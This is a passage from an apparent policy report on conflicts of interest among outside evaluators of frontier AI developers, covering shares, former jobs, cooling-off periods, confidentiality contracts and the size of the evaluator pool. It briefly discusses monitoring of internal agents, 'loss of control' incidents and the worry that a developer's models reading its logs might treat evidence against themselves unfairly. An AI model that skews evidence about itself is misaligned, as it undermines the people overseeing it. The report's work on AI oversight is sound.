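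It was also demanding. Even a shareholder who waited until March 2025 to sell would have received about a nineteenth of Anthropic's price at the end of November 2026. An investor's personal stakes are also only part of the problem. Hogarth was a partner in Plural, a venture capital firm, and a partner usually can't sell a fund's investment in one company because of his own public appointment. He would have to stay out of decisions affected by such interests.

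Recusal is the only remedy that doesn't depend on a buyer, a trustee or the developer's consent. The evaluator loses nothing by it, though her employer has to do without her help where she knows the most. For the researcher with locked-up Anthropic shares, it might have to last well into 2027. If she evaluated OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models in the meantime, her shares would give her a reason to be harsh. A large consulting firm could move her to work outside AI, but an organisation that evaluates only a handful of frontier developers might have nothing suitable for her until she had sold her shares.

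## Whether former staff and advisers go easy on a developer

Even after selling her shares, the safety researcher is still a former employee of the developer, which she left in March 2026. Some people would expect her to go easy on her old colleagues. Others would expect her to be the toughest person on the team, because she knows where the weak points are and may have left in anger.

If loyalty is the stronger influence, a former employee will find fewer faults at her old employer than a colleague would, but will be as strict as anyone with other developers. Her leniency should be greatest soon after she leaves. Psychologists explain such loyalty by social identity, meaning that people who belonged to an organisation still see it as part of themselves and judge it more kindly.

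If a former insider's knowledge matters more than her loyalty, she will find extra faults at her old employer, and they will hold up when a colleague checks them. A grudge would also lead her to report extra faults, but some of them wouldn't hold up or would be less serious than she claimed. Counting faults therefore can't distinguish expertise from hostility. Loyalty and expertise can also offset each other, so a former insider who finds two extra faults and excuses two others will look unbiased on average.

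### Judging a former employer

Research on people who judge a former employer is thin, and none of it concerns AI. The closest evidence is about accountants at the SEC who review companies' published accounts, many of whom used to work for a big accounting firm. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes research on them by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that accountants who came from Deloitte, KPMG, EY or PwC are less likely to detect an error in accounts that their former firm audited. These accountants had no financial stake in the outcome and no continuing relationship with the company or its auditor.

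The result fits the loyalty hypothesis, but shared training could also explain it. Someone who trained at Deloitte learned Deloitte's way of handling doubtful items, so she may overlook an error for the same reason that Deloitte's auditors did. Similarly, an evaluator who learned at OpenAI what good monitoring looks like could miss flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, however hard she tried to be fair. Working with a colleague who trained elsewhere would help more than promising to be impartial.

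In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) found no systematic difference between the results of SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had come from elsewhere, such as straight from law school. This was true even of lawyers from firms that often defended clients against the SEC. They judged results by how much the SEC collected in damages, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They had 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case, and 141 of these involved lawyers from private firms.

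That is mildly reassuring about former insiders in general, but the sample is small enough to hide a modest bias. The test also measured only whether these lawyers were soft on the kind of company their old firms defended, not whether they were soft on the old firms themselves, which is what matters for an evaluator assessing her old developer.

Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, studied people who oversaw their old firm. A company's audit committee can dismiss the outside auditor, and some committee members used to be partners at that auditor. The study covered 22,840 yearly observations of companies that used one of the four largest accounting firms between 2004 and 2012. About 6% had such a former partner on the committee. Those companies were 35% less likely to dismiss the auditor in the following year. Only about 3% of companies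 dismissed their auditor in a typical year, so the difference is roughly one percentage point.

The same companies were 21% less likely to have to correct their accounts later. They also paid 3% less for their audits, which were finished sooner. Former partners of other accounting firms had no comparable effect on quality, so general accounting experience doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Christensen and colleagues conclude that former partners keep their old firm in place longer and help it do better work, perhaps because they know how it operates and can talk easily with its staff.

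This result is consistent with both hypotheses. A committee might keep the auditor out of loyalty, or because the audits really were better. A company corrects its accounts only when somebody finds an error and admits it, so fewer corrections could also mean that more errors went unfound or unadmitted, which a committee member who wanted to protect her old firm might prefer. All these people had left the auditor at least a year before joining the committee, so we can learn little from the study about someone who left recently.

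None of the three studies found former insiders to be harsher. Assuming the same about AI would be risky, because some researchers have left AI developers roughly because they believed the companies endangered humanity, which is rarely why people leave accounting firms. Others leave after a quarrel. CNBC reported that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If either of them joined an evaluator next year, OpenAI could reasonably worry about a grudge, though an evaluator could also reasonably want to hire them.

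### Pleasing a future employer, or impressing one

Researchers know much more about people who hope to work for the organisation they are judging. Here too, one hypothesis is that an evaluator might soften her findings to please a developer that could hire her, and the opposing one is that she might work harder to show the developer how good she is.

Credit-rating agencies have provided some of the best data. Their analysts grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and borrowers often hire these analysts. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* cited a Wall Street Journal count of analysts who since January 2006 had joined companies they had helped to rate. The Journal counted 82 from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's. The Moody's total equalled 7.5% of the analysts it employed at the time of the count.

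Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, tested whether such analysts had favoured their future employers. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies they covered. This difference makes the finding persuasive, because a generally optimistic analyst would have inflated every company's rating. The inflation was modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

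Patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent, showed a larger effect. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million US patent applications with the examiners who handled them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms typically write inventors' applications and argue for them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among the specialists in each technology, so examiners can't easily pick weak or strong ones.

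Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally have approved 50 applications would have approved 56 to 59 from a future employer. Other researchers later cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests some of the inventions weren't very good.

The leniency went beyond the firm that eventually hired the examiner. Other firms in the same ZIP code, where she might also have looked for work, got 6.2% to 11% more patents. Examiners who later left for private firms, unlike those who stayed at the patent office, were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. These patterns make it harder to argue that examiners merely came to like one firm and then went to work there.

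Evidence for the opposite hypothesis also comes from the rating agencies. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of bundled loans and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious bank that put together and sold such securities. Kempf judged the analysts' accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected their ratings. A separate team made the corrections, so the analysts couldn't protect their own records. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks.

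That alone might only mean banks hire talented people. Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job also made analysts work harder, using changes in how many people the banks were hiring and the departures of analysts who had started in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. By both methods, when an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, her ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate.

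But Kempf also found some favouritism. A bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its securities, though optimism in general didn't improve her chances of a job. An analyst could therefore be careful nearly all the time but generous when it might help her get a job.

Evidence on the SEC's trial lawyers also leans towards the encouraging hypothesis. DeHaan and colleagues followed 336 of them through 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007, and 31% left for private law firms. Those who left had on the whole been no softer than the others, and those who joined firms that often fought the SEC had been tougher. Joining a firm in the top quarter for experience of such cases, rather than one with average experience, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

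Some of the findings are less favorable to the departing lawyers. Lawyers based in Washington who later joined the specialist firms were less likely to have brought cases that also led to criminal proceedings. In their last year at the SEC, departing lawyers charged chief executives less often, though a comparison of 15 lawyers' last cases with their own earlier ones found no difference. The researchers could study only cases the SEC brought, so they would have missed any investigation a lawyer dropped to please a future employer. A similar study of AI evaluators would miss any lead an evaluator decided not to follow up.

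### Which of these jobs resembles evaluation

The results differ partly because the employers wanted different things. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants a lawyer who knows how to win such cases, so a prosecutor gains by being formidable. A firm that applies for patents wants them granted. Another difference is that deHaan and colleagues found no SEC lawyer in their sample who joined a law firm he had opposed in court.

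Developers hire evaluators mostly for their skill at finding flaws, which should encourage evaluators to find some. An embedded evaluator who discovers a gap in a company's monitoring shows that skill to people who might hire her. But she could impress them just as well by telling them about the gap privately and describing it gently in the report. The developer benefits from her skill but may not benefit from her public criticism, so the hope of a job could make her work better and her reports milder. Kempf found a similar pattern of accuracy in general and generosity towards the bank that was hiring.

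The incentive can be as large as the one from shares. Suppose a developer would pay an evaluator $300,000 a year more than her nonprofit does, and she would expect to stay for four years. If a softer report raised her chance of getting the job by two percentage points, it would be worth:

$300,000 × 4 × 0.02 = $24,000

That is more than the $15,000 in the earlier example of an evaluator with $3 million of shares. But the two percentage points are a guess, and the true figure could be negative. If the developer mostly wants people who write tough reports, she would lose money by writing a soft one.

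People who leave can also affect the judgement of their former colleagues. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked former audit partners in a client's management to worse audits, apparently because the auditors hesitated to challenge someone who had recently been a partner at their firm. More recent research suggests that this has been less of a problem since the American reforms of 2002. In the SEC study, companies paid lower damages when their law firms employed many former SEC lawyers, but did no better on the other two measures. METR's staff might have a similar difficulty if their contact at Anthropic had been a colleague at METR a few months earlier.

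A move from an inspector to a firm it inspects can also do some good. UNC Kenan-Flagler describes a study of people who left the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The researchers identified 104 former inspection staff who had taken senior jobs at the 11 largest audit firms, and compared these moves with 2,361 inspection results. Firms with more deficiencies in their audits hired more of these people, and later inspections found fewer deficiencies. The improvement came in the years after the new staff arrived, rather than in the year they arrived, which would fit with their fixing the audits but also with their teaching the firm how to pass an inspection.

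### What this means for cooling-off periods

The evidence for restricting moves from an evaluator to a developer is stronger than the evidence for restricting moves the other way. Two large studies found that people favoured the particular firm that later hired them. Of three studies on leniency towards former employers, one of SEC accountants found it, one of lawyers did not, and one of audit committees had a result in between.

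These findings don't show that evaluators should wait years before taking any job in the industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results don't justify cooling-off rules on their own, because such rules could deter talented people or weaken an incentive to do the work well. Judging by Kempf's figures, the second effect could be large. She expects a broad ban to do more damage than one that covers only companies an analyst has recently rated.

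For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be a bar on joining a developer they have recently assessed, though they could still join its competitors. This is hard to arrange because there are so few developers. METR's risk report of early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a bar on joining any of them would have left the people who wrote it with few options besides xAI. The rule would work better if it applied only to people who carried out an embedded assessment or decided a report's conclusions. Someone who ran one test on four companies' models could then still join any of them.

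A narrow bar on later jobs with developers would miss some of the leniency, because patent examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but didn't. An evaluator who hopes to work in the industry one day may go easy on all developers. No cooling-off period of reasonable length would remove that hope, and paying evaluators better might help more.

None of these studies compared waiting periods of different lengths. The best evidence they offer is that SEC lawyers charged fewer chief executives in their last year at the agency, and even that result disappeared in the smaller comparison. A year is a sensible starting point mainly because auditors already use it. It may deter evaluators more than it deters auditors, because AI changes quickly and the developer may no longer need what the evaluator knows. A determined developer could promise to hold the job open, so the rule should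 cover offers and negotiations as well as the start date. Banning job talks during the assessment is a small burden and deals with the most obvious problem.

For people coming from a developer, the one study that found leniency points to a longer but milder restriction. Kubic and Toynbee's research suggests a cooling-off period for newly hired regulators, but the bias they found took several years to fade, longer than the 12 months in California's new law. It also faded while people were working as regulators, as they took on the habits of their new profession, so someone who takes a year off between the two jobs may still have her old habits when she returns.

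For the researcher, this favours recusal over a waiting period. She could join the evaluator immediately, assess other developers for her first two years or so, and take no part in judgements about her old employer. She could still give her colleagues factual information if her contracts allow it. Developers may obstruct this arrangement. Reuters reported that measures under discussion in October 2026 to protect trade secrets included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, a small evaluator with most of its staff inside her old employer would have trouble finding her other work.

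### Contracts that follow people out

Employees who leave a developer usually remain bound by promises they made to it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Under OpenAI's documents, people who didn't sign could lose their vested equity, and the company could exclude former staff from tender offers.

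This gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet even if they had no warm feelings for OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, has said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Most people in his position would have signed, and outsiders could not have known why they said so little.

Sam Altman apologised within days of the report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the threat should never have been in its documents. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. They still had to keep its secrets, but OpenAI released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless it had made the same promise in return.

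At least one leading evaluator, Beth Barnes, had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, her former employer. The agreement was still in force when her team tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. She has said that OpenAI later told her by email that it was releasing her from the clause. She wasn't sure the email was legally binding, because the agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Jacob Hilton, who went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said that he had signed one too, and only to avoid losing his equity.

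Anthropic, like OpenAI, asked some departing staff to promise not to disparage the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained these promises and that the company was removing them. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

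Ordinary confidentiality duties get less attention than promises not to criticise, but they restrict evaluators more. Such a promise matters mainly for criticism based on public information, because a confidentiality agreement already covers nearly everything a person saw inside. This weakens the argument that former insiders are useful because they know where to look. Suppose the researcher remembers that her old employer's monitoring system ignored one kind of traffic. If she tells her new colleagues, she may break her agreement. Even steering them towards the right logs could be a breach, since these agreements commonly forbid using confidential information as well as revealing it.

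The US trade secrets statute protects her if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover telling a colleague at METR, and a weak monitoring system may not violate any law.

An embedded assessment could avoid most of this difficulty. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they ask for, or explain the specific reason for refusing. If the researcher's colleagues can see the monitoring system themselves, the developer loses little by letting her talk about it. The agreement for the assessment could say that former employees on the team may use what they know for that purpose, so that the developer doesn't decide how much they can help.

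The clause wouldn't help her inform the public. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. A former employee working on such a project has promised confidentiality twice, once as an employee and once through her new organisation.

A developer's current employees may also become reluctant to talk. After OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if he is right, former employees become more valuable to evaluators as current employees stop answering questions.

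### Advisers and board members

Rules on former jobs can miss advisers, who may never have been employees. Advisers' ties to a developer also vary widely, from a week's paid consulting three years ago to a current seat on the board.

Paid advice is the easiest tie to understand, since it combines past income with the hope of more. The most worrying evidence from other fields also concerns paid advice. Members of drug advisory committees who sat on one company's advisory board were much more likely to vote for its drugs. An evaluator can treat paid advice like a job, by asking when the work ended and whether anyone has discussed more work.

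Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, taking a salary of one dollar and no equity. He loses no money if xAI does badly, but if someone asked him whether its safety plans were adequate, he might be judging his own suggestions.

How much Hendrycks's conflict of interest matters depends on the kind of evaluation. His centre helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for AI models, and in 2025 xAI, which he advised, advertised its Grok 4 model's score on the test. The conflict is tolerable here because other groups can repeat the test, which they couldn't do if he had instead spent a month inside xAI and reported that its safeguards were good.

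Hendrycks had a separate financial conflict through Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. He held shares in it while his centre's lobbying arm was sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors. Critics said he stood to profit from the law he was promoting. In July 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature (the governor vetoed it that September), he announced that he would give up his stake and continue to advise the company without pay. Giving up the shares went further than disclosure and ended his financial interest in the company's success, though presumably he still wanted it to do well.

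Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had a conflict of interest that was harder to end. He was a co-founder of Gray Swan when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and the following month he became chair of the board's safety and security committee. The announcement of his appointment to the board said he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser but didn't mention recusal.

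Kolter's two roles can conflict even if he owns no OpenAI shares. If OpenAI paid Gray Swan to test a model, he would have an interest in the tester while heading the committee that oversees the model's safety. If Gray Swan tested a model from Anthropic, Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, would be helping to govern Anthropic's main competitor. He could have handled the first conflict by staying out of decisions about which testing companies OpenAI hires and how much weight to give their results. That might be awkward for the chair of a safety committee, since judging such results is a large part of the job.

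An adviser can greatly reduce her conflict of interest by refusing money, as Hendrycks did. This doesn't work for a director, who owes a legal duty to the organisation whether or not it pays her. OpenAI's board in 2024 governed a nonprofit, so its directors owed that duty to its mission and not to shareholders, but Kolter still shared responsibility for the company's decisions. A board member who evaluated the developer would be checking decisions she had helped make or failed to stop. She should not take part in an outside evaluation of that company, even in a narrow technical role, and leaving the board wouldn't qualify her to review what it decided while she was there.

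## How many qualified evaluators strict rules would leave

Every rule on shares, former jobs or advice bars some people from some evaluations, so evaluators need others to send instead. Charnock et al. and Brundage et al. both worry that too few people have the expertise, but neither gives a number. No evaluator seems to publish how many of its staff came from a developer or hold shares in one, and no survey appears to cover the whole field. The claim that the pool is small therefore rests on expert judgement. These experts know the field well, but some work for evaluators that would have to turn people away under a strict rule.

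### Headcounts

METR had about 35 employees in August 2026, and CNBC reported in October that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Vals AI is about the same size. Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research appear to employ a few dozen people each at most. The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the largest specialist group, with more than 100 technical staff by its own account in 2025. Its US counterpart has been much smaller. Faculty had about 400 people when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, but most build AI systems for customers.

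Excluding most of Faculty's staff, the total is a few hundred people. This overstates the supply of qualified evaluators, because it includes people who run payroll or write policy papers, and because someone who can design a good biology test may not know how to attack a monitoring system. But it also leaves out academics and freelancers.

One evaluator can also grow by hiring staff from another, which doesn't enlarge the pool of qualified people. METR's November list includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist when he helped to analyse the Hugging Face attack that summer. If he has changed jobs, he is an example of this.

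An anonymous survey of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum could, within weeks, count evaluators' ties to developers. It would need to ask whether each person holds shares in a developer, advises one or used to work for one, when they left, and which developer each tie involves.

### Plenty of money at METR, too few people

The best-known sign of scarcity comes from a summer 2026 interview with Business Insider, in which Beth Barnes said METR was short of talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though its job postings offered up to $503,000 a year. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that she would ideally make the team many times larger and that there was far more work than METR could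 cover.

There does seem to be money to pay evaluators. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At the highest advertised salary, $71 million would pay for about 140 person-years of work, before any other costs.

The *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a more optimistic account of METR's hiring than Barnes does, and describes strong interest from candidates. METR hired researchers out of top PhD programmes, gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, and found an experienced chief operating officer. A progress report is meant to please donors, and Barnes was making the case for a bigger field, so some difference in tone is unsurprising. Both accounts could also be true if there are many talented newcomers but few people who can judge a developer's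 safeguards unsupervised.

A high salary may not be enough to attract the second group. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page, but developers also give employees shares, which METR, as a nonprofit, can't. The safety researcher who left Anthropic in March with $300,000 of vested shares gained about $900,000 on them by the end of November, which is nearly two years' pay at the top of METR's range. Someone who leaves a developer for METR already forfeits any unvested shares, and a rule that made her sell the rest would make moving more expensive. Strict rules could therefore shrink the pool of evaluators by discouraging people from joining, as well as by excluding those who do.

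Other organisations are short of money too. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says that the EU's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards and that the nonprofits helping it need funding soon. The grants it describes are small by METR's standards: $500,000 for a FAR.AI team that tests whether models will manipulate people, and $200,000 for similar work at Apart Research.

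Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC, and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But it mainly tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, which takes different skills from judging whether a developer's monitors would catch a misbehaving agent. Kevin Werbach, who runs an AI accountability centre at the Wharton business school, told CNBC that the ecosystem of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

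The people best prepared for embedded work are probably still at the developers. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing faster than humans can control. If one in fifty of them became an evaluator, the field would gain about 26 people who know how these companies work and care about the risks. Nearly all would have recently worked at a developer, and most would probably own shares.

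### One hundred qualified people

Without a count, an invented example can at least show which features of a rule matter. Suppose 100 people are qualified to evaluate frontier developers, of whom 30 hold shares in a developer, 25 recently left a job at one, and 10 advise one.

If nobody has more than one of these ties, excluding all three groups removes 65 people and leaves 35. If the ties are independent, so that a shareholder is no more likely than anyone else to be an adviser, the number left is:

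100 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 47

If every recent leaver and every adviser also holds shares, the ban removes only the 30 shareholders and leaves 70 people. The true figure would probably be between 47 and 70, because evaluators' shares mostly come from their former jobs. For example, if 20 of the 25 recent leavers still hold shares and the 10 advisers have no other tie, 55 people remain.

All these figures assume that a tie to one developer keeps a person out of evaluations of every developer. Apollo's recusal rule and US conflict law are narrower. Suppose the ties are spread evenly among five developers, so that each has six shareholders, five recent leavers and two advisers in the pool. The table shows how many people could then help evaluate any one developer.

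| Overlap between ties | Any tie excludes a person everywhere | Shares exclude a person everywhere, other ties only at that developer | Every tie excludes a person only at that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 63 | 87 |
| Independent | 47 | 65 | 88 |
| Complete | 70 | 70 | 94 |

If each tie disqualifies a person only from evaluating the developer it concerns, so many people remain that the overlap between ties hardly matters. All 100 can still evaluate some developer, as long as each is assigned to one they have no tie to. The middle column shows the effect of also excluding people who hold shares in a developer's rivals, which the narrow rule ignores. This excludes many people, but still far fewer than the broadest ban if few people have more than one tie.

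Real ties won't be spread evenly. If 40% of them concerned a single developer and no ties overlapped, the narrow rule would leave only 74 people to evaluate that company. It might well be the company that most needs evaluating, since large, long-established developers have the most former staff.

The length of the cooling-off period matters as much as its scope. If people leave developers at a steady rate, and the 25 recent leavers all left within the past year, a two-year period would cover 50 people. The broadest ban would then leave 10 people if no one had more than one kind of tie, and about 32 if the ties were independent of each other. Shareholdings may become less of a problem over time, at least at Anthropic, as the lock-up ends and holders can sell.

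Counting all 100 people equally also ignores differences in skill. Suppose only 20 of them could lead an embedded assessment, and 15 of those have ties because they learned the work at a developer. The broadest ban would leave five possible leaders for five developers, so nobody could step in if one fell ill. The narrow rule would leave 17 for each developer if the 15 were spread evenly across the developers.

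### How many people the work needs

The first embedded assessments needed very few people. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and three people spent six days at OpenAI that summer. Later ones are much larger. Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October, and the November agreements that Mowshowitz describes include four months of work within OpenAI by a team of six from Apollo, about 35 times as much labour as the March exercise. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI will take six weeks, and the two organisations plan another of about eight weeks in early 2027.

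A single question can occupy several people for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some of her colleagues had worked "for the last few months" on how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously and to cover at least three areas: how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as people intend. Two people for each area would make a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. Five developers would need 30 people. A second team at each developer, to check the most important judgements, would bring the total to 60, not counting cover for leave.

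METR lists 25 technical staff. If all six METR employees at Anthropic are technical staff, they are nearly a quarter of that group, and sending six to each of four developers would take 24 of the 25. In the hypothetical pool, a ban that left 47 people would leave enough for one team at every developer but not two, while the narrow rule would leave enough for two teams at each.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. METR is so far the only one in the top tier, which does the deepest work. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared the top tier with bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. If METR lost its place because of a conflict of interest, an evaluator from a lower tier would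 have to learn Anthropic's systems before replacing it.

Investigating incidents adds work that evaluators can't schedule in advance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Most of the others were presumably smaller. But if outsiders had spent as long on each of the 80 as three people spent on site after the Hugging Face attack, a combined 18 working days, they would have needed 1,440 days, or about six and a half years of one person's work. The outside tests in the EU's Code of Practice draw on the same people, and from 2028 the annual audits in Illinois will too. The Code lets a developer go ahead without an evaluator if it can't find a suitable one.

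Far fewer evaluators would be needed if they visited developers in turn. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as an interim measure, with extra visits after serious incidents, but don't consider them equivalent to a permanent team. If a team spent two months a year at each of five developers, six people could cover all five instead of 30, though each developer would have no resident evaluator for ten months of the year.

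### Working at two developers at once

Developers may also restrict where evaluators work to keep their secrets from rivals. According to Reuters, a measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

METR plans to work inside both companies under its agreements of October and November. If the measure applied to organisations, METR would have to choose one company, and the other would lose the most experienced embedded evaluator. If the measure applied to individuals, METR could keep both contracts by sending different people to each company.

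Even the milder version would be hard on specialists. If five developers each need an expert in reading a model's internal workings for one day a week, one person could serve all five. The proposed rule would require five experts, each with four days a week to fill with other work. It would also waste some knowledge, since an evaluator who has seen two monitoring systems may notice that one lacks a check the other has. METR's risk report of early 2026 compared information from four companies in this way.

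A team could still review developers one after another, because the reported measure applies only to simultaneous work. A waiting period between developers would increase the number of teams needed. If a team had to wait six months after each two-month review, it could do one every eight months, and reviewing five developers each year would take four teams instead of one.

Developers could protect their secrets in ways that rule out fewer evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which limit who inside METR knows what. These limits can keep evaluators working at Anthropic from learning what another team has seen at OpenAI. They don't help when one specialist works with both companies, because she can't forget what she learned at one while working at the other. Reuters also reported a proposal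 to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work. That wouldn't exclude any evaluators, but an engineer might be less candid with them about a broken safeguard if a colleague were in the room.

### What happened on drug committees

The United States has already tried to limit the role of experts with conflicts of interest in drug regulation. The FDA relies on roughly 50 advisory committees, and for years it freely gave waivers to members with conflicts. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine recommended that a substantial majority of each committee be free of significant ties. Congress went further the next year and told the FDA to cut its waiver rate by 5% of the 2007 level each year, to three-quarters of that level in 2012. In 2008 the agency's own guidance said that people with more than $50,000 in relevant interests would generally not take part, even if the committee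 needed them.

The FDA commissioned a study of whether it could find experts of equal standing without conflicts of interest, a question that AI evaluators now face. Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, examined the advisory committee members who attended a sample of meetings and reported in October 2007. It measured expertise using factors such as publications and experience. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers tended to score higher than those without.

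The consultants also looked for possible replacements. They thought the FDA might, with considerable effort, find some people of similar standing with fewer conflicts. They considered the prospect of a committee with no conflicts at all speculative. Public records couldn't show whether a candidate had undisclosed ties or would agree to serve, and a long list of publications is only a rough sign that someone will judge a drug well. A similar study of AI evaluators would have even less evidence to use, because much of the relevant experience produces no publications.

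FDA committees had trouble filling their seats during these years. FDA officials, drug companies and some patient groups blamed the conflict rules, and in 2012 Congress repealed the limit on waivers but kept the requirements to disclose them. By the FDA's own figures, the agency had stayed well below the limit, so supporters of strict rules could reasonably question whether the limit had caused the vacancies.

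The rules may have done harm even though waivers went unused. Officials may have stopped inviting people who would need a waiver, and some experts may have declined because they didn't want to disclose their finances to the government. But seats can also stay empty because vetting is slow, the pay is modest and the meetings take days. The FDA still had unfilled seats years after the repeal, so the limit is very unlikely to have been the only cause.

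The FDA's experience isn't a clean experiment, because the limit and the tougher guidance arrived within a year of each other and no comparable group of committees was exempt from both. The committees kept meeting, and the FDA kept approving drugs. The comparison also makes strict rules look more workable than they would be in AI evaluation, because medicine has so many more experts. A cardiologist disqualified for owning shares can be replaced from among thousands of colleagues, many of them at universities that have no drug to sell. If the FDA found, even with so many experts to choose from, that its members with conflicts were on average more accomplished than the rest, the same should be true in a field of a few hundred people.

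In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA could find more candidates without conflicts, who would not need waivers, by recruiting more widely, including among retired experts and specialists in statistics and epidemiology. The FDA had been short of candidates partly because it kept recruiting from the same sources.

### Finding and training more people

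AI evaluators could also recruit more widely. Some tasks in an embedded assessment aren't specific to AI. Checking what an agent has permission to do, for instance, has much in common with ordinary computer security, and far more people work in that field than in AI safety. Someone who has spent ten years testing the security of banks' networks probably owns no unlisted shares in an AI developer, though she would need help with the parts of the assessment that depend on how models behave.

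Evaluation organisations may already recruit more widely than their critics assume. In one online discussion, a person who hires for METR estimated that only two or three of its employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. Another participant disagreed, because he recognised about half the names on the staff list from four to eight years around the field. They may have been counting different things, since people can spend years on short projects without a full-time job. Either way, people can evidently join without having worked at a developer.

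Training new evaluators takes time from experts, who are already scarce. Suppose 20 experienced evaluators each spend a fifth of their time for a year teaching one newcomer. The field loses the equivalent of four experts that year but gains 20 evaluators if all the newcomers stay. That is worthwhile unless the four were needed after an accident. The newcomers would own no shares and have no former colleagues at a developer, but some would hope to work for one, and the evidence of bias is strongest for that tie.

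Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for specialties. This could help fill the gap, because a newcomer could qualify to test permissions without being able to judge a whole company. They also want legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith, which would let people learn the work outside a developer without fear of a lawsuit. They hope evaluators can automate much of the procedure, but that is harder to rely on. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI agents that read most of the transcripts were often unreliable, and an evaluator who uses a developer's models to read that developer's logs has to consider how those models would treat evidence against themselves.

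### Academics, loans and mixed teams

Universities are the obvious source of people who have never worked for a developer, and academics' salaries don't depend on being invited back as evaluators. But the FDA found conflicts of interest on its drug committees, which consisted largely of academics. Professors of computer science consult for developers, accept their research money and computing credits, and send students to work for them. A professor who has never been employed by a developer may therefore still have other conflicts. Professors also have to teach, so they may be free for a summer but unavailable for continuous work.

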